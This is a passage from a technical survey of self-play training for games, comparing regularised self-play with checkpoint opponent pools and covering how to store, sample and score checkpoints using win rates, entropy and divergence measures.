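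Maidment and colleagues tested EMAgnet on Kuhn poker, a four-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, and rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs. They also used two game modifications from *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026), which builds on both uniform-reference PPO and EMAgnet. One adds a forfeit action with a worse result than any normal outcome. The other makes players walk across a small grid to the square for their chosen action and forfeit if they don't reach any such square in time, so most sequences of steps are dominated. The comparison methods used PPO with a uniform reference and reduced the pull towards it either linearly or by a power law, as Ataraxos does. The table gives average exploitability over 24 seeds.

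| Game | Uniform, linear | Uniform, power law | EMAgnet, latest policy | EMAgnet, averaged policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0.240 | 0.311 | 0.314 | 0.249 |
| Goofspiel | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Rock-paper-scissors on a grid | 0.367 | 0.500 | 0.281 | 0.179 |
| Goofspiel on a grid | 0.683 | 0.429 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| Kuhn poker on a grid | 0.055 | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

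The differences in ordinary rock-paper-scissors were not statistically significant, but in every other game, one of the two EMAgnet policies was significantly less exploitable than both uniform methods. EMAgnet also learned faster on the grids. In rock-paper-scissors it converged within 2 million steps, while the linear schedule made no progress for about 7 million.

These are small games, and each method had a generous tuning budget of 700 settings per game. The averaged policy was often the better of the two, which suggests deploying the average even when it isn't the reference. Sokota and colleagues did so with Ataraxos, after finding that a running average of its weights played at least as well as the latest version and varied less between runs.

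### Two direct comparisons

Few experiments compare a checkpoint pool with current-policy self-play while holding the learning method fixed. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) does so for a four-player card game in which the first player to get rid of 13 cards wins. One PPO agent trained against its current self and another against earlier checkpoints. Each then played 1,000 games against three copies of a scripted bot, where equal skill would give a win rate of 25%. Against the strongest bot, the agent trained against its current self won 43.5% of games and the one trained against checkpoints won 40.6%. Current-policy self-play also did better against two weaker bots, and again when Patwa replaced PPO with a method that learns action values.

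Patwa suggests that old checkpoints make mistakes the learner can already punish, so games against them teach it little. This is plausible for a run of 5,000 batches of 64 games, in which the policy was still improving quickly. Patwa adds that the pool might do better with longer training. But each agent had a single training seed, and a gap of 2.9 percentage points over 1,000 games could arise by chance even without variation between training runs.

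The runs may also have differed in the amount of training data. In current-policy self-play, the learner controls all four seats and trains on every decision, while against a fixed opponent it controls only one seat. If the checkpoint runs worked the same way, the learner had only about a quarter as many decisions per game to train on, which could explain the gap even if stale opponents had no effect.

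The entropy bonus made a bigger difference than the choice of opponents. Without it, the agent trained on current play won only 37.1% against the strongest bot, and it often chose one action more than 90% of the time, even in ambiguous positions. The win rate was 43.5% with an entropy coefficient of 0.05 and 39.7% with 0.10.

*FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) reports a more favourable result for pools in a two-player fighting game. The game delays each action by eight frames, so players often have to predict the opponent's move instead of reacting to it. The paper compares EMAgnet, PPO with a fixed entropy bonus, PPO with one that shrinks to zero, and a pool with prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP), which favours stored opponents that often beat the learner. With the pool, the learner played its current self in 80% of games, the same share as OpenAI Five, and one of 16 stored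 checkpoints in the rest. Each method had five seeds and 25 million steps.

The PFSP agents had a positive average return against all three rivals. The researchers then estimated exploitability by training new agents to beat each finished policy. By this measure, PFSP did not differ significantly from either version of PPO. The PFSP agents and the PPO agents with a shrinking bonus had the same listed settings apart from the pool, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the pool's effect. The comparison suggests that the pool made agents better at beating other self-play agents without clearly making them harder to beat for an opponent trained to do so. With five seeds per method, though, the researchers could have missed a moderate reduction in exploitability.

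EMAgnet also beat both versions of PPO head to head, yet it was the most exploited of the four, which seems to conflict with its results in the small games. But McDonald and colleagues tuned all their methods only by brief trial and error, make no claim about which is best, and used a learning rate ten times higher for EMAgnet than for the others. I would take the reversal only as a warning that EMAgnet needs tuning.

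### Why the results differ, and what to choose

Patwa's checkpoint agent played only old opponents, while the FootsiesGym agents played them in a fifth of their games, with those they already beat appearing less often. FootsiesGym's designers chose a fighting game without long attack combinations because that leaves mostly cyclic play, where old opponents should be most useful, whereas a beginner at Big 2 has many straightforward improvements to make. Big 2 also has four players, so the two-player equilibrium guarantee does not apply. Patwa measured wins against scripted bots, which can favour a different policy from the one that is hardest to exploit.

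For a two-player zero-sum game with a limited budget, regularised self-play with a well-tuned entropy bonus is the better starting point. If most actions are dominated, a running-average reference is worth comparing with the uniform one. Saving checkpoints is still worthwhile, because matches between them, like those Sokota and colleagues ran, can reveal forgetting. If later versions lose to earlier ones, and a stronger pull toward the reference or a slower schedule doesn't fix it, it is probably worth playing about a fifth of the games against a pool. The two methods can be combined, as in the FootsiesGym pool agents, which already had an entropy bonus.

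A pool makes more sense from the start when the aim is to exploit opponents' mistakes, since a learner that plays only its current self gets little practice at spotting them. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that remembers earlier hands and learns to exploit weak play. The agent trains against a league of its strongest versions, a set of scripted policies with deliberate flaws, and a buffer of past checkpoints, which may make errors that the scripted policies don't.

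Neither method reliably preserves a strategy that is hard to discover. One special attack in FootsiesGym requires holding a button for 15 steps and then releasing it with a direction, which random play does about once in 100,000 attempts. Almost none of the agents learned to use it. PPO with a fixed entropy bonus used it briefly and then stopped. Stronger regularisation towards uniform play would make the sequence even rarer, and a pool could preserve the attack only if someone saved a checkpoint while the agent was still using it.

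## Storing checkpoints and choosing which one to play

A developer who uses an opponent pool has to decide how often to save the policy, how many copies to keep and which to discard. They also have to divide the training games between the current policy and the pool, choose opponents from the pool, and decide how long to keep playing each one. This loop makes all of those choices for a two-player game:

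```
pool = [copy of policy];  win_rate = [0.5];  seen = 1

for update = 1, 2, 3, ...
    if update is 1 or a multiple of 200:            # hold time
        for each group of parallel games:
            with probability 0.8: opponent = current policy
            otherwise: opponent = pool[i], with probability
                       proportional to (1 - win_rate[i])^2 + 0.01

    play full games against each group's opponent; update policy

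    if update is a multiple of 2,000:               # save interval
        seen = seen + 1
        if pool has a free slot:
            add copy of policy, with win_rate 0.5
        else, with probability (number of slots / seen):
            overwrite a random slot; set its win_rate to 0.5
        play evaluation games; refresh every win_rate
```

The save interval, hold time and grouping come from *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated robots trained in one-on-one contests such as sumo and boxing. The 80% share comes from OpenAI Five. These settings are reasonable starting points, but nobody has shown that they suit games in general.

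### How often to save

Berner and colleagues added OpenAI Five's current policy to its pool every ten training iterations. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, saved far less often. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) report copying each main agent every 2 billion steps, or roughly every 11 hours at their training speed. The *starcraft player* module in the open-source library DI-engine uses the same interval by default. McDonald and colleagues trained for only 25 million steps on FootsiesGym, a much smaller game, so that interval would have produced no checkpoints. They saved every 614,400 steps, which gives 40 checkpoints per run.

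The right interval between checkpoints depends on how fast play changes. In the best-response cycle of the bluffing game, the players return to the same pair of habits every four switches. Saving after every fourth switch would fill the pool with copies of one pair, while saving after every second switch would capture both of each player's habits. If consecutive checkpoints get almost identical results against the rest of the pool, the interval is probably too short and wastes space on near-copies. The pool may be missing habits that appeared and disappeared between saves if each new checkpoint beats the one before it by a wide margin.

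Some programs save a checkpoint when the learner passes a test instead of at fixed times. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained *TiZero*, a program for simulated 11-a-side football, and added a version to the pool once it performed well against the versions already there. This keeps out failed versions, but a learner that keeps cycling through the same strategies may never pass, so the pool stops growing when new versions are most needed. Vinyals and colleagues used a win-rate test for some of AlphaStar's agents, with a time limit after which the program saved a copy anyway.

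### How many to keep

Disk space rarely limits the size of a pool, since even a copy of OpenAI Five takes about 640 megabytes. A frozen opponent may need less than the full network, because it only has to choose actions. AlphaStar has 139 million weights but uses only 55 million of them to play.

GPU memory is a tighter limit than storage. Rho and colleagues ran 4,096 games in parallel and found that loading a separate opponent for each took too much memory. They divided the games into ten groups that each shared one opponent, so only ten frozen policies and the learner had to be in memory at once. A training run can therefore store many more opponents than it uses at any moment.

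Old checkpoints can also stop working when the network or the game changes. Berner and colleagues changed OpenAI Five's network or its version of the game more than twenty times in ten months, and each time they converted the trained policy so that training could continue. Anyone who makes such changes has to convert the stored opponents too in order to keep using them.

### Which checkpoints to discard

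Keeping every checkpoint loses no strategies, but it dilutes them. If the program draws uniformly from n checkpoints, a strategy that appears in only one of them gets 1/n of the pool games, and that share shrinks with every save. Measuring the learner's win rate against every opponent also takes more compute as the pool grows.

Keeping only the most recent K checkpoints is simple, but it loses every older strategy. In the fictitious-play run described earlier, one player repeated the same habit for 104 rounds. By then, a window of that player's last 100 versions would have contained only that habit, so the other player could have forgotten how to respond to the alternative.

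Reservoir sampling, which neural fictitious self-play uses for its training examples, also works for checkpoints. The first K checkpoints fill the K slots. After that, when the nth checkpoint arrives, the program stores it with probability K/n, overwriting a slot chosen at random. Each of the n checkpoints produced so far is then in the pool with probability K/n.

The proof is by induction. Before the nth checkpoint arrives, each earlier one is in the pool with probability K/(n − 1). The new checkpoint replaces any particular stored one with probability K/n × 1/K = 1/n, so that one survives with probability (n − 1)/n. The chance that an earlier checkpoint is still in the pool is therefore

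K/(n − 1) × (n − 1)/n = K/n,

the same as for the new one. The claim is true at n = K, when the pool holds everything, so it stays true after every later save.

A uniform draw from the reservoir is thus equivalent, on average over the random replacements, to a uniform draw from the whole history, as fictitious play requires. But any single reservoir can miss a short-lived style. McDonald and colleagues used 16 slots, so by the end of a run each of the 40 checkpoints had a 40% chance of remaining in the reservoir. A style that lasted for only one checkpoint would have a 60% chance of being lost, and one that lasted for three would have a 20% chance. The newest checkpoint may not get a slot, so the program has to play the current policy separately.

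A fourth rule keeps the strongest versions. In *AlphaHoldem*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2022) trained a program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against the K past versions with the highest Elo ratings. Elo gives each player one number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts the result of a match. They compared five ways of choosing opponents, using 650 million training samples for each.

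| Training opponents | Elo |
|---|---|
| K highest-rated past versions | 1597 |
| Current self | 1033 |
| Single best past version | 1024 |
| Recent versions, drawn uniformly | 931 |
| Several agents training together | 892 |

A gap of 564 rating points corresponds to an expected score of about 96% for the higher-rated agent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the two lowest-rated methods need more data. For the last method, this is plausible if its agents had to share the 650 million samples. They didn't test a reservoir of the same size as the K-best pool, so the table doesn't show which is better. They also don't report how much the results varied between training runs.

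Elo is also a poor way to detect forgetting. In StarCraft II, Vinyals and colleagues found that self-play without a pool produced a high Elo but more forgetting, measured by the agent's lowest win rate against any past version.

The K-best rule can discard the opponent that the learner will need next. Suppose a pool for the bluffing game contains eight near-copies of "always bluff, always call", one "never bluff, always call" and one "never bluff, never call". The last of these loses to the eight near-copies, so it has the worst average result, and the K-best rule drops it if the pool is limited to nine policies. The best reply to most of the remaining pool is "never bluff, always call", and the discarded policy was the only one of the ten that beats it.

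### How many games to play against the current policy

Most of these programs play more games against the current policy, or a very recent copy, than against older ones.

| Program | Current or latest version | Other games |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | 80% | past versions, by quality score |
| FootsiesGym agents | 80% | 16 stored versions, by PFSP |
| Rho and colleagues' robots | 60–80% | older versions, uniformly |
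| TiZero, first step | 80% | older versions |
| TiZero, second step | no fixed share | whole pool, by PFSP |
| AlphaStar's main agents | 35% | whole league, by PFSP (50%); selected opponents (15%) |

In AlphaStar, the agent plays the remaining 15% of its training games against past versions of itself that it can no longer beat and against agents trained to exploit it. If there are none, it uses those games for self-play.

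When a program plays 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against a pool of old checkpoints, the pool games can supply less than 20% of the training data, because self-play provides decisions from both seats. If the program uses all of this data and games are equally long, only 0.2/(1.6 + 0.2), or 11%, of the learner's decisions come from games against the pool. Raising that share to a fifth would require playing old opponents in a third of the games.

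Playing against the latest saved checkpoint differs slightly from playing against the current policy, which changes at every update. A checkpoint stays fixed long enough for the learner to work out a response, which is why Rho and colleagues used checkpoints. In three training runs per game, their final policies won or drew more than half of their games against every earlier checkpoint tested, but they did not compare this rule with others.

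### How to draw from the pool

Uniform sampling follows fictitious play most closely and needs no win rates, but it wastes many games once the learner beats most of the pool. Sampling only recent versions wastes fewer games but, like storing only recent versions, can miss the learner's weaknesses against older ones.

OpenAI Five gave each stored opponent i a quality score qᵢ and drew that opponent with probability pᵢ proportional to e^qᵢ. A new checkpoint started with the highest score in the pool. Scores stayed the same when the learner lost, but when it beat a stored opponent, that opponent's score fell by η/(Npᵢ), where N is the number of stored opponents and η is 0.01.

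Dividing by pᵢ corrects for how often each opponent plays. If the learner beats opponent i with probability xᵢ, the average fall in qᵢ per pool game is

pᵢ × xᵢ × η/(Npᵢ) = ηxᵢ/N.

Each opponent's score falls in proportion to the learner's win rate against it, so opponents that still beat the learner end up playing most of the games. The adjustment is slow. Suppose there are 100 stored opponents, and the learner beats one half the time and another 90% of the time. The odds of drawing the first rather than the second take about 25,000 pool games to grow by a factor of 2.7. The adjustment is also erratic for opponents that rarely play. If an opponent has a draw probability of 0.0001, a single lucky win for the learner cuts its odds of being drawn by a factor of 2.7. Scores never rise, so that opponent regains its share only as the scores of others fall.

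The spread of these probabilities is a useful measure of progress. Berner and colleagues found that mostly recent versions were sampled while OpenAI Five was improving quickly, and that the sampling reached much further back when progress slowed.

Prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP), which Vinyals and colleagues introduced for AlphaStar, chooses opponents by win rate. If the learner beats an opponent with probability x, PFSP draws that opponent with a probability proportional to a function f(x). The default is (1 − x)^k, where a larger k concentrates more games on the hardest opponents. The alternative, x(1 − x), favours even matches.

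Suppose the pool has three opponents, which the learner beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. With k = 2, their weights are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.8² = 0.64. Dividing by their total, 0.90, gives probabilities of about 1%, 28% and 71%. With x(1 − x), the weights are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.16, and the probabilities are 18%, 50% and 32%. The table also shows uniform sampling and the less skewed k = ½ that McDonald and colleagues used.

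| Weighting | Beats 90% | Beats 50% | Beats 20% | Learner's average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 33% | 33% | 33% | 53% |
| (1 − x)^½ | 16% | 37% | 47% | 43% |
| (1 − x)² | 1% | 28% | 71% | 29% |
| x(1 − x) | 18% | 50% | 32% | 48% |

Squared weighting is right when the aim is to have no bad matchups and the learner already wins some games against its hardest opponents. Suppose a learner beats 99 of 100 stored opponents every time and always loses to the last. It wins 99% of its games under uniform sampling, so training does little to fix the weakness. With squared weighting, every pool game is against the opponent it can't beat.

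Squared weighting fails when the learner never wins, because all its games end alike and the results give almost no information about which actions were better. The function x(1 − x), where x is the learner's probability of winning, is the variance of a win-or-lose result, so it favours the opponents whose games are least predictable. Vinyals and colleagues used it for struggling main agents and for exploiters.

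Poker needs a different measure of difficulty because luck decides most single hands. The share of hands won is a poor measure of who plays better, and PFSP based on it would be close to uniform sampling. Average winnings, rescaled between 0 and 1, work better but take many hands to measure. Zhao and colleagues needed 100,000 hands to find that AlphaHoldem beat Slumbot by 112 ± 16 thousandths of a big blind per hand. With 1,000 hands, the margin of error would have been about 160, larger than the lead.

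### How long to hold an opponent

The shortest sensible time to keep the same opponent is one full game, because switching policies between moves would not reproduce the pool's mixed strategy. Keeping an opponent for longer means loading checkpoints less often. Rho and colleagues kept each one for 200 updates.

Keeping the same opponent for many updates is safer when several groups of games play different opponents at once. If all games used the same opponent for 200 updates, the learner could adapt to that one and start forgetting how to play the others, which is the problem the pool is meant to prevent. With ten groups, each with a 70% chance of playing the latest checkpoint, about three are playing older opponents at any time.

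### Signs that a pool is failing

Stale opponents are the easiest failure to spot, because the learner wins nearly all its pool games. Sampling by win rate helps only if some opponents in the pool are still hard to beat. If none are, the developer should use those games for self-play instead, but keep testing the learner against old checkpoints. Under (1 − x)² weighting, an opponent that the learner is estimated to beat 100% of the time gets no more games, so the developer would not learn from training that the learner had forgotten how to beat it. The small constant in the loop above prevents this.

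Noisy win rates make the draw probabilities jump around even when the policy has barely changed. If the learner's true win rate is 50%, it will still win at least eight games out of ten about 5% of the time, and eight wins cut the squared weight from 0.25 to 0.04. If its true win rate is 90%, it has a 35% chance of winning all ten, which would cut the weight to zero. McDonald and colleagues played separate evaluation games each time they saved a checkpoint, averaged the results over time, and reset a slot's estimate to 50% whenever a new policy replaced the old one. Averaging makes the estimate lag behind when the learner is changing quickly.

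Near-duplicates can crowd out a rare style even when each choice of opponent seems sensible. If the pool holds 15 similar policies that the learner beats half the time and one unusual policy that it beats 20% of the time, squared weighting gives the unusual one only 15% of the pool games. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) describes a version of this problem in a card game with hidden information. Its pools started with only fixed opponents, and PFSP chose the learner's own snapshots more often as they accumulated. In one setup, the learner mostly stopped playing the pool's only fixed opponent within the first 3% of training. That opponent moved at random, so playing it less did little harm, but a stronger opponent unlike the rest of the pool may need a reserved share of games. Developers can detect duplicates by looking for stored policies with almost identical results against all other opponents.

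When opponents are too hard, the learner's win rate in pool games stays near zero. This can be fixed by switching to x(1 − x) or a smaller k until the learner starts winning.

### Older comparisons of drawing rules

Lin and colleagues compared TiZero's two-step method with each step alone and with pure self-play. In the first step, the learner plays the latest checkpoint 80% of the time until it can beat that checkpoint. In the second, it plays the whole pool under squared PFSP. Over three seeds, the combination learned fastest and finished strongest in tic-tac-toe and in Connect Four on a four-by-four board. In tic-tac-toe, its pool was also the most varied, with a diversity index of 8.11, compared with 7.19 and 7.15 for the single steps and 6.65 for pure self-play.

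This is weak evidence for games with hidden information. Players can see everything in both test games, so neither requires bluffing or any other randomised play. The full football program was much stronger than its rivals, but Lin and colleagues did not repeat its 45-day run with other drawing rules, so we can't tell from its success which rule to use.

Zhong and colleagues took opponents from a group of agents in training instead of from stored checkpoints. Their program trains several pairs of agents, plays every match between the two sides, and trains each agent against the opponent that does best against it. This resembles PFSP with a very large k, but it is less likely to overwhelm a weak learner because all the candidates have had the same amount of training. In a small soccer game with simultaneous moves, agents trained this way learned faster than agents that played their latest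 version or their best past one. Agents that played random past versions learned slowest.

The comparison counts games per agent, so it understates the total training required by a method that trains several agents at once. On the same machine, simulated sumo took about 2.4 hours with a single learner, 10.8 hours with four pairs and 20.8 hours with eight. Zhong and colleagues point out that training the same number of agents separately would take about as long, but a developer who needs only one good policy still has to train the others. Zhong and colleagues' proof that the latest policy converges doesn't extend to neural networks.

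### Language-model players

Recent experiments with language models support the case for evenly matched opponents. In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model play six games, including Kuhn poker and liar's dice. Its opponents were a random player, a copy of itself, and a tree-search program at six strengths. The model won 57% of games against the random player and between 5% and 35% against the search program. They then trained a separate model on the games from each matchup and tested each against the same four opponents. The model trained on the self-play games did best on average.

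Games between unequal players gave the model fewer distinct actions to learn from, because the stronger side kept winning in the same way. Duplicating examples from games against the weakest search program to match the amount of self-play data made the results worse. Matching the balance of good and bad actions as well lowered the win rate by a further 3%. This suggests that the variety of examples matters more than their number. But each model learned from one batch of games against one fixed opponent, so the experiment tests the effect of opponent strength, not of a growing pool of checkpoints.

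Two other papers report problems with a single frozen opponent. In *MARSHAL* (2025), models trained against fixed expert opponents did much worse on games outside their training set than models trained by self-play. *Search Self-play* (2025) pairs a model that writes search questions with one that answers them. When only the answering model trained, its reward quickly levelled off near 0.9, a clear case of a stale opponent. Neither result is evidence against a pool whose members keep changing.

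*Beyond Successful Play* (2026) trained models on a repeated game between a hider and a seeker, and after every 75 updates the previous version became the new frozen opponent. This is a pool with one slot, so it can't protect against cycles. In a separate run of 300 updates against one frozen copy, strength did not rise steadily across six checkpoints, which is a good reason to test several before deploying one. In self-play, the seeker's average winnings grew from 6.8 to 17 points per match, and the hider's losses grew by the same amount. A win rate averaged over both roles would hide that change, so a pool for an asymmetric game should keep a separate estimate for each role.

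Some language-model agents learn by writing notes instead of changing their parameters, so their checkpoints have to include the notes. For TactiCrafter, the Minecraft system that specialised against its own copy, *PillagerBench* suggests erasing the notes about the opponent when the system faces a new one, while keeping what it has learned about the game.

When training does change a model's parameters, small adapters greatly reduce the storage a large pool needs. An adapter is a set of extra weights that modifies a fixed base model. *PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) trained eight adapters on one 7-billion-parameter model. Each takes up only tens of megabytes, and the software can run several in the same batch without loading another base model. A hundred adapters of 50 megabytes each would need 5 gigabytes, while a hundred full copies of the model, at two bytes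 per parameter, would need about 1.4 terabytes. *SPIRAL* (2025), which trains language models by self-play on two-player games, updates every parameter, so each of its checkpoints would be a full copy.

PopuLoRA shows that many versions can share a machine, but its adapters were teachers and students that were all still training, so it doesn't show that old versions make useful opponents. Adapters also tie the pool to one base model. If the developer switches to a newer model, the stored opponents still need the old one to play as they did before.

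## Selecting checkpoints by how they act: action entropy and its limits

A developer who selects checkpoints by age, by rating or at random ignores how they act, and can end up with a pool of near-copies. Action entropy is the easiest behavioural score to compute, because it uses only the probabilities that each policy already produces. It works well for spotting entropy collapse but poorly for choosing opponents, because a pool needs policies that differ from one another and action entropy measures only how random each one is.

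### Scoring a checkpoint

Write H(π, s) for the action entropy of policy π at information state s, which is −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s) over the legal actions. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and an even choice between two actions has an entropy of 0.693 nats, or one bit. A checkpoint's score is the average Σ d(s) H(π, s), where d(s) is the share of the sampled decisions that occur at s. To compare several checkpoints:

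1. Play equal numbers of games with every checkpoint, in every seat, against opponents from the whole pool. At each decision, record everything the acting player has seen and which actions are legal. Draw a sample of, say, 10,000 decisions.
2. Give every checkpoint the same sample. Set the probabilities of illegal actions to zero and rescale the rest to add up to one.
3. Divide each entropy by the logarithm of the number of legal actions, so that it runs from 0 to 1. Leave out decisions with only one legal action.
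4. Average the results.

Skipping the second step can distort the score. If a network gives 60% to an illegal action and 20% to each of two legal ones, its raw entropy is 0.95 nats, but it can only play the two legal actions, and an even choice between them has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Patwa's network for Big 2 avoids this problem by scoring only the legal card combinations. Without the third step, decisions with many options dominate the average, because an even choice among 20 actions has over four times the entropy of an even choice between two.

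Several legal actions may also have the same effect. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026), a study of agents in simple video games, handles this by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions. The same study shows why a checkpoint should include the rule for choosing actions. In a maze game called Heist, the trained policies completed about 29% of unfamiliar levels when they sampled from their probabilities and about 5% when they always took the most likely action. A policy that always takes its most likely action has zero entropy in play, whatever probabilities its network outputs. Random play completed about 32%, so a policy can also keep a lot of entropy because it has learned little.

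### How the choice of states changes the score

In the version of the bluffing game with a second bet, a bettor who makes the first bluff 10% of the time and the second 50% of the time has entropies of 0.325 and 0.693 nats at the two decisions. Against a caller who always calls, this bettor reaches the second decision with only a tenth of its weak cards, so its average entropy over its own decisions with weak cards is 0.36 nats. On states from the games of a bettor who always makes the first bluff, both decisions are equally common, and the same policy averages 0.51 nats.

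Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, measured entropy in three ways while training language models to operate a computer terminal. They computed training entropy on the newest batch of attempts at each update, self-entropy on 200 attempts by the finished policy, and fixed-state entropy on the same 200 recorded attempts for every checkpoint. Their two main training methods ranked in the same order on self-entropy and fixed-state entropy, so the difference can't be only because one policy visited different states.

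A shared sample of states makes checkpoints comparable, but it includes states that some of them would never reach. A network's action probabilities in those states may be mostly left over from early training. It is therefore worth also computing the score on the states each policy reaches in its own play. A large gap between the two scores is a reason to look at individual decisions.

### What entropy misses

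In the original bluffing game, a bettor who always bluffs and one who never bluffs both have zero action entropy when they hold a weak card. Two copies of a bettor who bluffs half the time have 0.693 nats each, the maximum. A developer who kept the highest-entropy checkpoints would keep the two copies and discard the other two.

Population entropy corrects part of this by measuring the randomness of the pool's average policy, π̄(a) = (1/n) Σₖ πₖ(a), at a given state. Because π̄ is an average,

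H(π̄) = −(1/n) Σₖ Σₐ πₖ(a) log π̄(a).

Replacing log π̄(a) with log πₖ(a) − log[πₖ(a)/π̄(a)] splits the sum in two:

H(π̄) = (1/n) Σₖ H(πₖ) + (1/n) Σₖ KL(πₖ, π̄).

The left-hand term of the result is the average action entropy. The other term, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from each policy to the pool's average, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is zero only when all n policies have the same action probabilities at that state, and it can't exceed log n.

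| Bettors in the pool | Average action entropy | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Population entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bluffs, never bluffs | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Bluffs half the time (two copies) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Bluffs half the time, never bluffs | 0.347 | 0.216 | 0.562 |
| Never bluffs (two copies) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Evaluating a pool requires the divergence, because population entropy can't distinguish the top two rows. The caller can't distinguish them either if the training program draws each bettor with equal probability before each hand, since half of weak cards become bluffs in both cases. But by changing the draw probabilities, the program can use the always-bluffer and the never-bluffer to produce any bluffing rate from 0 to 1, including the equilibrium rate of one third, while the two copies always produce a rate of one half.

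*Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2021) rewarded groups of five agents for population entropy in Overcooked, a two-player cooperative cooking game. In one kitchen, the largest reward weight raised population entropy from 0.988 to 1.791 nats. The maximum with six actions is log 6, or 1.792, so the average policy was almost uniform. The divergence between five policies is at most log 5, or 1.609, so at least 0.18 nats of the final entropy came from randomness within the agents, and all of it could have. The paper's videos show agents that differ more and are harder to predict, so divergence and randomness probably both grew. *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution* (2022) instead rewards the divergence alone.

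### Entropy as a bonus, an alarm and a selection score

Hardly any published work selects stored opponents by action entropy. Most studies use it as a training bonus or a warning sign. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that developers should monitor and control entropy throughout training, because many policy-gradient methods reduce it by default. Patwa added an entropy bonus in Big 2 partly because average entropy was falling steadily.

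The closest thing to entropy-based selection is a rule in *Search-E1* (Liang, Ma and Chen, 2026), a method for training a language model to answer questions with a search engine. The method alternates two kinds of training, one of which is self-distillation. Each new round starts from the checkpoint with the best validation score among those that kept at least 85% of the entropy they had before the latest self-distillation stage. This makes sense for a single model that must keep exploring. In an opponent pool, the same rule could remove a player that always bluffs, even though its extreme play makes it a useful opponent.

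Existing pools use other criteria. The program in *Alpha-Kitten* adds a snapshot every 10,000 games and never removes one. Zhao and colleagues kept an early, a middle and the best version of each agent. *An Open-Ended Learning Framework for Opponent Modeling* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2025) ranked opponents by how well each did against an agent trained to beat it, then picked from the ranking at equal intervals.

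Some evidence also suggests that extra entropy does little by itself. In the terminal experiments, one of the two training methods produced a model with more entropy and a better chance of solving a task within 16 attempts. When Zhang and colleagues made the other model's sampling random enough to match that entropy, its success rates changed by at most 0.7 percentage points, and it solved no additional tasks.

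### Comparing pairs of policies

A simple way to compare two checkpoints is to average KL(πᵢ, πⱼ) over a shared set of states. For n checkpoints this takes n(n − 1) comparisons, while comparing each checkpoint with the pool's average takes n. Either way, each network processes the states only once. A more serious problem is that KL has no upper limit. It is infinite between a checkpoint that always bluffs in a given state and one that never does, so one such state in a sample of 10,000 makes the average infinite.

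*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) uses exp(−KL) instead, so an infinite divergence becomes a similarity of zero. Another option is the Jensen–Shannon distance, the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two policies, which *JSON-Bag* (2025) averages over game states to compare game-playing agents. This distance is bounded and symmetric, and it obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two policies is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

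McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) proposed expected action variation in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They describe it as the chance that two randomly drawn agents act differently in the same state, and warn that randomness within policies affects it. Taken literally, that chance is one half for two copies of a policy that bluffs half the time. But they base the calculation on the total variation distance, ½ Σ |πᵢ(a) − πⱼ(a)|, which is zero for the two copies if it uses exact probabilities.

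All these scores can rise because of differences that don't affect strategy. In *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, Fu, Du and colleagues (2023) give the example of a football team with one idle player far from the ball. If two versions of the team differ only in which buttons that player presses, their strategies are the same, but an action-based score can still be high.

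Average divergence can understate differences at rare information states. Suppose one poker policy always folds to a large re-raise and another always calls, but they otherwise play identically. If they face such a re-raise once in 1,000 decisions, their average divergence is only 0.0007 nats, yet the difference could decide the biggest pots. Sampling equal numbers of decisions from each betting round and pot size helps, as does recording the largest differences alongside the average. However, differences at states that neither policy can reach don't affect play.

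### Comparing whole games

A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one game. Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, compare policies by the trajectories they produce, because a player with hidden information may need to act on the whole history and not just on what is visible now. In its basic form their measure is

(1/n) Σₖ Σ_τ P(τ | πₖ) log[P(τ | πₖ)/P̄(τ)],

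where P̄(τ) is the average probability of trajectory τ across the pool. The deal and the game's other random events have the same probability under every policy, so they cancel in the ratio. *Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement* (2023) writes the measure as the entropy of the average minus the entropies of the separate policies, which is the earlier identity applied to whole games.

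Nobody can list every trajectory in a large game, so the developer has to sample games from each policy and compute how likely each game is under all the other policies. Tiny differences can also push the score to its maximum. Two deterministic policies that differ only in a meaningless opening move never produce the same trajectory, so they score the maximum 0.693 nats. To reduce this effect, Lupu and colleagues compare actions around each time step t, raising the probability of an action at step t′ to the power γ^|t − t′|. Setting γ to 1 gives the formula above, while setting it to 0 compares one action at a time, so the same two policies would score about 0.007 nats in a 100-move game. The full paper applies the measure to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards.

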